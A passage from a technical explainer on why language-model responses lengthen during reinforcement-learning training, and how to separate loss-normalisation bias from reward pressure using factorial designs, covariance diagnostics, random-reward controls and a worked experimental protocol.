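Code protects a program only if changing that code has little or no effect on the program's output, whereas any token dilutes the penalty on a wrong answer, whether it is part of a sensible calculation or of repeated gibberish. Protection also takes an extra generation to affect length, while the dilution happens in the same update that scores the response.

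### Fixing the procedure instead of the score

Both fields have fixes for length growth that don't change the fitness function or reward. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) lists changes to the genetic operators as a common way to control bloat, alongside parsimony pressure. In Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues changed the loss but not the reward.

This similarity is useful to an engineer, but it is weak evidence that the two mechanisms are alike. A designer can also leave the fitness function alone and change how fitness determines the number of offspring, for example by using larger tournaments, which is closer to changing the loss normalisation. Size-fair crossover changes which programs exist in the next generation, whereas Dr. GRPO, given the same responses and rewards, changes only how far the update moves the probabilities of those responses.

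The closest experiment in genetic programming is probably Dignum and Poli's, in which a rule against frequently repeated parents made programs longer without any change to crossover. Growth still depended on crossover to keep supplying new programs of different lengths.

Loss normalisation also has a standard of correctness that crossover lacks. The gradient of expected reward determines how much each response should count, so an engineer can calculate how far a divisor departs from that weighting. No comparable formula determines which subtrees crossover should exchange, so researchers have to judge a new operator by the programs it produces.

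## How can one tell optimiser bias from reward pressure in a training run?

To separate optimiser bias from reward pressure, an experimenter has to change the loss normalisation and the reward one at a time, and measure how length relates to reward in the model's own responses. A rise in response length is not enough to identify the cause, because the reward can lengthen or shorten responses under the same loss function, and the loss normalisation may add to that effect or counteract it.

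### Length can change when only the reward does

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with PPO. They used a frozen value model, which estimated how likely each response was to be correct, in place of an answer checker. The estimates were fairly accurate but biased against longer responses. The correlation between estimate and length was −0.43 among responses to the same problem with the same outcome.

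Four runs subtracted a correction for this bias at different strengths. Strength was measured as the correction's spread within a group of eight responses, expressed as a percentage of the score gap between correct and wrong responses.

| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in response length | Responses at the token limit by the end | Peak and final accuracy, AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
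| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 5% | 23.8%, 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 23% | 24.2%, 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 26% | 25.4%, 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 97% | 29.2%, 16.2% |

All four runs used the same PPO settings and made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Response length stayed flat when the same settings were used with ordinary correctness labels. The reward is therefore the best explanation for the opposite trends. The sizes of the changes are harder to compare because the runs with stronger corrections also lasted longer, and each strength had only one run. The 5,120-token limit probably also held back growth in the longest run.

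When Li and colleagues turned the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Once a response passed the threshold, adjusting its length to raise the score further did not increase the reward.

The growth in the longest run was mostly useless. The average response stated its answer about twice at the start of the run and 68 times near the end, and accuracy finished below its starting value of 21.2%. The reward caused this growth, even though it looks like bloat, so useless growth is not evidence of optimiser bias.

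A small change to the reward can affect response length. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes training a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Responses quickly became shorter when only the answer earned reward, but stayed close to their original length when the required format earned reward too. The two versions reached similar accuracy.

In training from human preferences, the reward usually comes from a learned model, and such models often give long responses higher scores. A length penalty can offset this but may have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token, using four seeds at each penalty strength. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual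 questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They argue that the penalty redirected the pressure from length to confidence, a shift that an evaluation on a fixed set of responses would miss.

Correctness rewards can also favour longer answers when those answers solve hard problems more often. This probably happened when Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to their data. A token limit favours shorter answers. In Li and colleagues' samples, only 8% to 14% of cut-off responses were correct.

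### Accuracy does not identify the cause

Nohara and colleagues provide evidence against attributing growth to the reward when accuracy rises and to the optimiser when accuracy falls. They trained three models with various length penalties and compared the resulting accuracy and response length. In many of the comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length.

On AIME 2024, the best Qwen3-4B-Base run with a length penalty that was stronger on problems the model usually solved scored 24.7%, with responses of about 6,600 tokens. Token averaging without a penalty scored 19.5%, with more than 12,000 tokens. But for Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised run.

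Responses can therefore grow past the most accurate length even when the loss is not divided by response length. Clipping also played no part in these runs, because they made only one update per batch. Rising accuracy is likewise weak evidence for reward pressure, since an optimiser bias that lengthened very short responses could also improve accuracy.

Whether the extra length is useful also depends on the measure. Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and found that the most common answer was correct more often as length grew. This held even where the accuracy of individual responses levelled off or fell because the answers became more scattered. Growth that looks like bloat to someone who uses one response could therefore be useful to someone who takes a majority vote.

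### Change only the normalisation

The most direct test is to repeat a run, changing only the divisor in the loss. If response lengths differ between the two runs by more than chance would explain, the normalisation contributes to the growth. If they grow equally, the cause is something the runs share, such as the reward, the data or clipping. The Dr. GRPO comparison doesn't isolate the divisor because it also changed how the advantages were scaled, while LUSPO comes closer to doing so.

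At the first update, both versions can use the same stored responses, so any difference in the update comes from the divisor. Later, each model trains on its own responses. If the division has made some wrong answers longer, the reward and the token limit then act on those longer answers. A difference after hundreds of steps is still an effect of changing the divisor, but it includes the reward's effect on responses that had already changed.

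The choice of measurement can change whether dividing by length appears to help. In Schwab's artificial task, dividing by length lowered the reward early on but raised it by the end. At half the usual learning rate, its average reward over the whole run was lower than without dividing, but it was slightly higher at the usual rate and higher at double the rate.

Changing the divisor also changes the size and noise of the updates. Schwab scaled the methods so that their expected first updates were the same size, but this does not remove the differences in noise that follow from He and colleagues' results.

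Schwab also repeated the experiment with every path set to 100 steps. The divisor should then make no difference once the updates have the same scale, and the results agreed to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. An engineer can run a similar check on one batch by passing the loss function the same length for every response and confirming that the gradients match after rescaling.

### Cross the loss with the reward

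A factorial design tests every combination of loss and reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four responses, which are 100, 200, 200 and 300 tokens long. The covariance formulas give the following rates of change in mean length, per unit of step size.

| Responses that earn reward | Token averaging | Sequence averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Both 200-token responses | 0 | +0.17 |
| The 100- and 300-token responses | 0 | −0.17 |
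| The 100-token response and one 200-token response | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| The 300-token response and one 200-token response | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| All four or none | 0 | 0 |

When the rewarded and unrewarded responses have the same mean length, only sequence averaging changes the overall mean length. The change can be an increase or a decrease, so an experimenter who averaged the results over different rewards might conclude that the divisor had no effect. When the reward favours short or long responses, both losses move length in that direction, but sequence averaging moves it further.

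The effects of the loss and the reward are therefore not additive. A claim that the optimiser caused 40% of the growth would hold only for a particular reward and set of responses, so it is better to report each combination separately.

Li and colleagues also tried a partial version of this design. They kept the reward with the strongest length correction but replaced PPO's advantages with group-relative ones. Length rose by 33.4%, almost the same as before, but over 90% of responses reached the token limit from step 150 onward instead of step 231. Both runs ended at the limit, so the speed of growth is more informative than the total.

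An experimenter can add a length bonus or penalty to the reward, but this risks the side effects that Lamparth and colleagues found. The experimenter can instead keep the correctness reward and choose problems on which correct answers tend to be longer or shorter.

### Track correct and wrong answers separately

Let q be the share of correct responses to a problem, and let L₊ and L₋ be the mean lengths of its correct and wrong responses. Between two checkpoints,

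change in mean length = q̄ × ΔL₊ + (1 − q̄) × ΔL₋ + Δq × (L̄₊ − L̄₋)

where Δ is the change in a quantity and a bar marks the average of its values at the two checkpoints. Suppose q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, correct responses shorten from 200 tokens to 190, and wrong ones lengthen from 400 to 440. The three terms are −5.5, +18 and −22.5, so mean length falls by 10 tokens even though wrong responses have grown by 40.

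The term with Δq measures the effect of correct responses becoming more common, which the reward favours. If this term explains most of the change, the length gap between correct and wrong responses is the likely cause. A 0/1 reward gives every correct response the same score and every wrong response the same score, so changes in L₊ and L₋ need another explanation. If correct responses get shorter while wrong ones get longer, division by length may be the cause, but the ordinary gradient can produce the same pattern. The evidence for division by length is therefore stronger if the pattern weakens when the division is removed.

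These calculations should use the same problems at both checkpoints, so that a change in difficulty does not look like a change in length. Each problem also needs both correct and wrong responses at each checkpoint, which excludes very easy and very hard problems.

### Compute the covariances from logged responses

The experimenter can calculate Cov(A, L) and Cov(A/L, L) from the advantages and lengths already recorded at each training step. Each covariance is calculated within a prompt's group of responses and then averaged over prompts, counting a prompt as zero if all its responses received the same reward. Dividing Cov(A, L) by the mean length puts the two on the same scale.

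If Cov(A, L) is positive, even a loss that weights all tokens equally should lengthen responses, so reward pressure is enough to explain the growth. If Cov(A, L) is zero or negative but Cov(A/L, L) is positive, growth under sequence averaging suggests that dividing by length is the cause. If both covariances are negative and responses still grow, the cause is probably something the simple model omits, such as clipping, momentum or the effects of training on other prompts.

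One can check whether the covariances predict later changes in length, as Langdon did in genetic programming. For a language model, the covariance that matches the loss in use should predict these changes better than the other does. If neither predicts them, the signs of the covariances are weak evidence about the cause.

### Estimate the direction of the update

The covariances assume that training can change each response's probability separately. Schwab's directional statistic uses the model's actual gradients instead, so it takes shared parameters into account. Let s_i be the gradient of response i's log-probability. The statistic is the average, over all sets of three different responses i, j and k, of

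r_i × (r_j − r_k)/L_j × (s_i · s_j)

The product r_i × s_i estimates the gradient of expected reward, and the factors with j and k estimate the length-divided update. Their dot product estimates how quickly that update would raise expected reward. A negative value means that the update would lower expected reward, which is strong evidence of harmful optimiser bias. A length bias can still be present when the value is positive, because an update can raise reward and distort length at the same time.

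One can adapt this average to length by replacing r_i with L_i. It then estimates how quickly the update would change mean length. Calculating it on the same responses with and without the division by L_j shows the immediate effect of the normalisation. For GRPO, j and k should come from the same prompt, because GRPO computes its baseline separately for each prompt. Schwab did not test this version.

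The main difficulty is noise. In Schwab's three-outcome example, the true value was negative, and the statistic had the correct sign in 75% of samples of 32 responses and 95% of samples of 512. A shortcut that uses the same responses for every factor was wrong on average for samples of 2 to 49. Schwab also derived an interval with guaranteed coverage, but with 512 responses it extended 0.304 on either side of the estimate, while the true value was about −0.0003. The statistic is therefore best suited to large samples at a few checkpoints.

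### Why random rewards are a weaker control

Random rewards may seem to be the counterpart of flat fitness in genetic programming. But flat fitness leaves crossover at work, whereas random rewards also remove the average effect of the normalisation. If the rewards are independent of the responses, then

E[A/L × ∇ log π(y)] = E[A] × E[∇ log π(y)/L] = 0

because the advantages average zero. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, give this argument for GRPO without clipping. If length stays flat under random rewards, the normalisation may still be biased when the rewards are real. If length moves the same way across many seeds, the likely causes are clipping or other parts of training that do not average out.

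Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned at random to each response. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for real rewards. The share of answers containing Python code also rose, from 65% to over 90%, although the model could not run the code. They attributed this to clipping, which they think favours tokens that are already likely.

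To test the explanation, they disabled clipping in three ways. Two changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. Accuracy stayed roughly level in these runs, but they also had an eighth as many updates, which could explain part of the difference. The third removed clipping from the code, and the results varied greatly between seeds, with some runs improving by chance. The experiment supports a role for clipping but does not isolate its effect well.

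Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found large differences between seeds. With random rewards, GRPO improved a model under one seed and made the same model worse under another. Performance stayed flat with RLOO, which uses the other responses' average reward as its baseline and does not clip. In a simple problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start. Those choices have no length, so dividing by length cannot explain the drift.

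Other researchers dispute how far clipping explains the gains in accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from, and reports similar gains with Llama and QwQ models. But clipping made the models' outputs less varied, which could change length independently of the reward.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open and also considers whether the test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given 60% of a problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Such contamination could explain an unexpected gain in accuracy, but not why length changed.

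*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes an inverted reward among its controls, which may be more useful for studying length. It gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones, which reverses every GRPO advantage. For a small step, this also reverses the effects of the reward and the normalisation, but may not reverse other causes of length change. Suppose that, from the same checkpoint, mean length rises by 30 tokens with the normal reward and falls by 10 with the inverted one. Half the sum of these changes, 10 tokens, is the part that does not depend on which answers earn the reward. Half the difference, 20 tokens, combines reward pressure and normalisation, which can only be separated by changing the divisor.

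Methods that take their baseline from other prompts allow a closer match to flat fitness, in which the experimenter gives each prompt a fixed reward of 0 or 1, whatever the response. If responses to prompts with a reward of 0 lengthen and responses to prompts with a reward of 1 shorten, division by length is the likely cause.

### A worked design

Suppose a model's average response grew from 1,500 to 2,500 tokens in a GRPO run with 0/1 rewards and sequence averaging. The run generated responses to 256 prompts at a time and used them for four updates of 64 prompts each. An experimenter has saved the checkpoint from step 100, when responses were already getting longer, and wants to know what caused the growth.

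1. **Measure the checkpoint.** Generate 32 responses to each of 3,000 training problems. Record every response's reward and length, and whether it reached the token limit. Compute both covariances and write down which way each loss should move length.
2. **Choose two sets of problems.** In one set, correct answers should be longer than wrong ones, and in the other they should be shorter. Match the sets on success rate and on how much lengths vary among correct and among wrong answers. Use 16 responses per problem to choose the sets and the other 16 to confirm the difference, because some problems will have qualified by chance.
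3. **Train four branches.** Run sequence averaging and constant normalisation on each set for 50 updates, generating responses to 64 new prompts for every update. This keeps clipping out of the comparison. Set C so that the first updates have the same size, and treat the standard deviation of rewards the same way in every branch. Reset AdamW's running averages at the start, since the saved ones come from sequence averaging.
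4. **Use five seeds for each branch.** Give both losses the same prompts in the same order, and compare them seed by seed. If the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, five pairs give a 95% interval of about 124 tokens either side of the average. Three pairs give about 248.
5. **Test clipping separately.** On a mixture of both sets, compare branches that generate 64 prompts for each update with branches that generate 256 prompts for every four updates. The number and size of the updates then stay the same. Repeat both versions with random rewards, again with five seeds.
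6. **Evaluate on fixed problems.** Before training and after 10 and 50 updates, generate 32 responses to each of 300 problems that no branch trains on. Set the token limit at twice the training limit, so that it hides less of the growth. Split the change in length into the three terms for correct and wrong answers, and record accuracy and the variety of outputs.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
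| Responses lengthen on the first set and shorten on the second under both losses | Reward pressure |
| Sequence averaging gives longer responses than constant normalisation on both sets | Division by length |
| The losses differ on only one set | Division by length, with an effect that depends on the reward |
| Responses grow only when the model reuses each batch for four updates | Clipping or outdated responses |
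| Responses grow in every branch, even where both covariances are negative | Shared parameters or another part of the optimiser |

The two sets may still differ in subject or style, so comparing losses on the same set gives stronger evidence than comparing the sets. Fifty updates may also be too few to reproduce all the growth in the original run. If the early results are clear, extending one pair of branches to 200 updates would show whether the difference lasts.

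The experimenter should decide in advance how to treat failed runs. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained with three seeds and discarded unstable runs, which left two runs for each of their smaller models. That may be reasonable in a study of which skills a model learns. But in a study of length, runaway growth may be what makes a run unstable, so discarding such runs could remove the effect being studied. It is safer to report the results with and without them.
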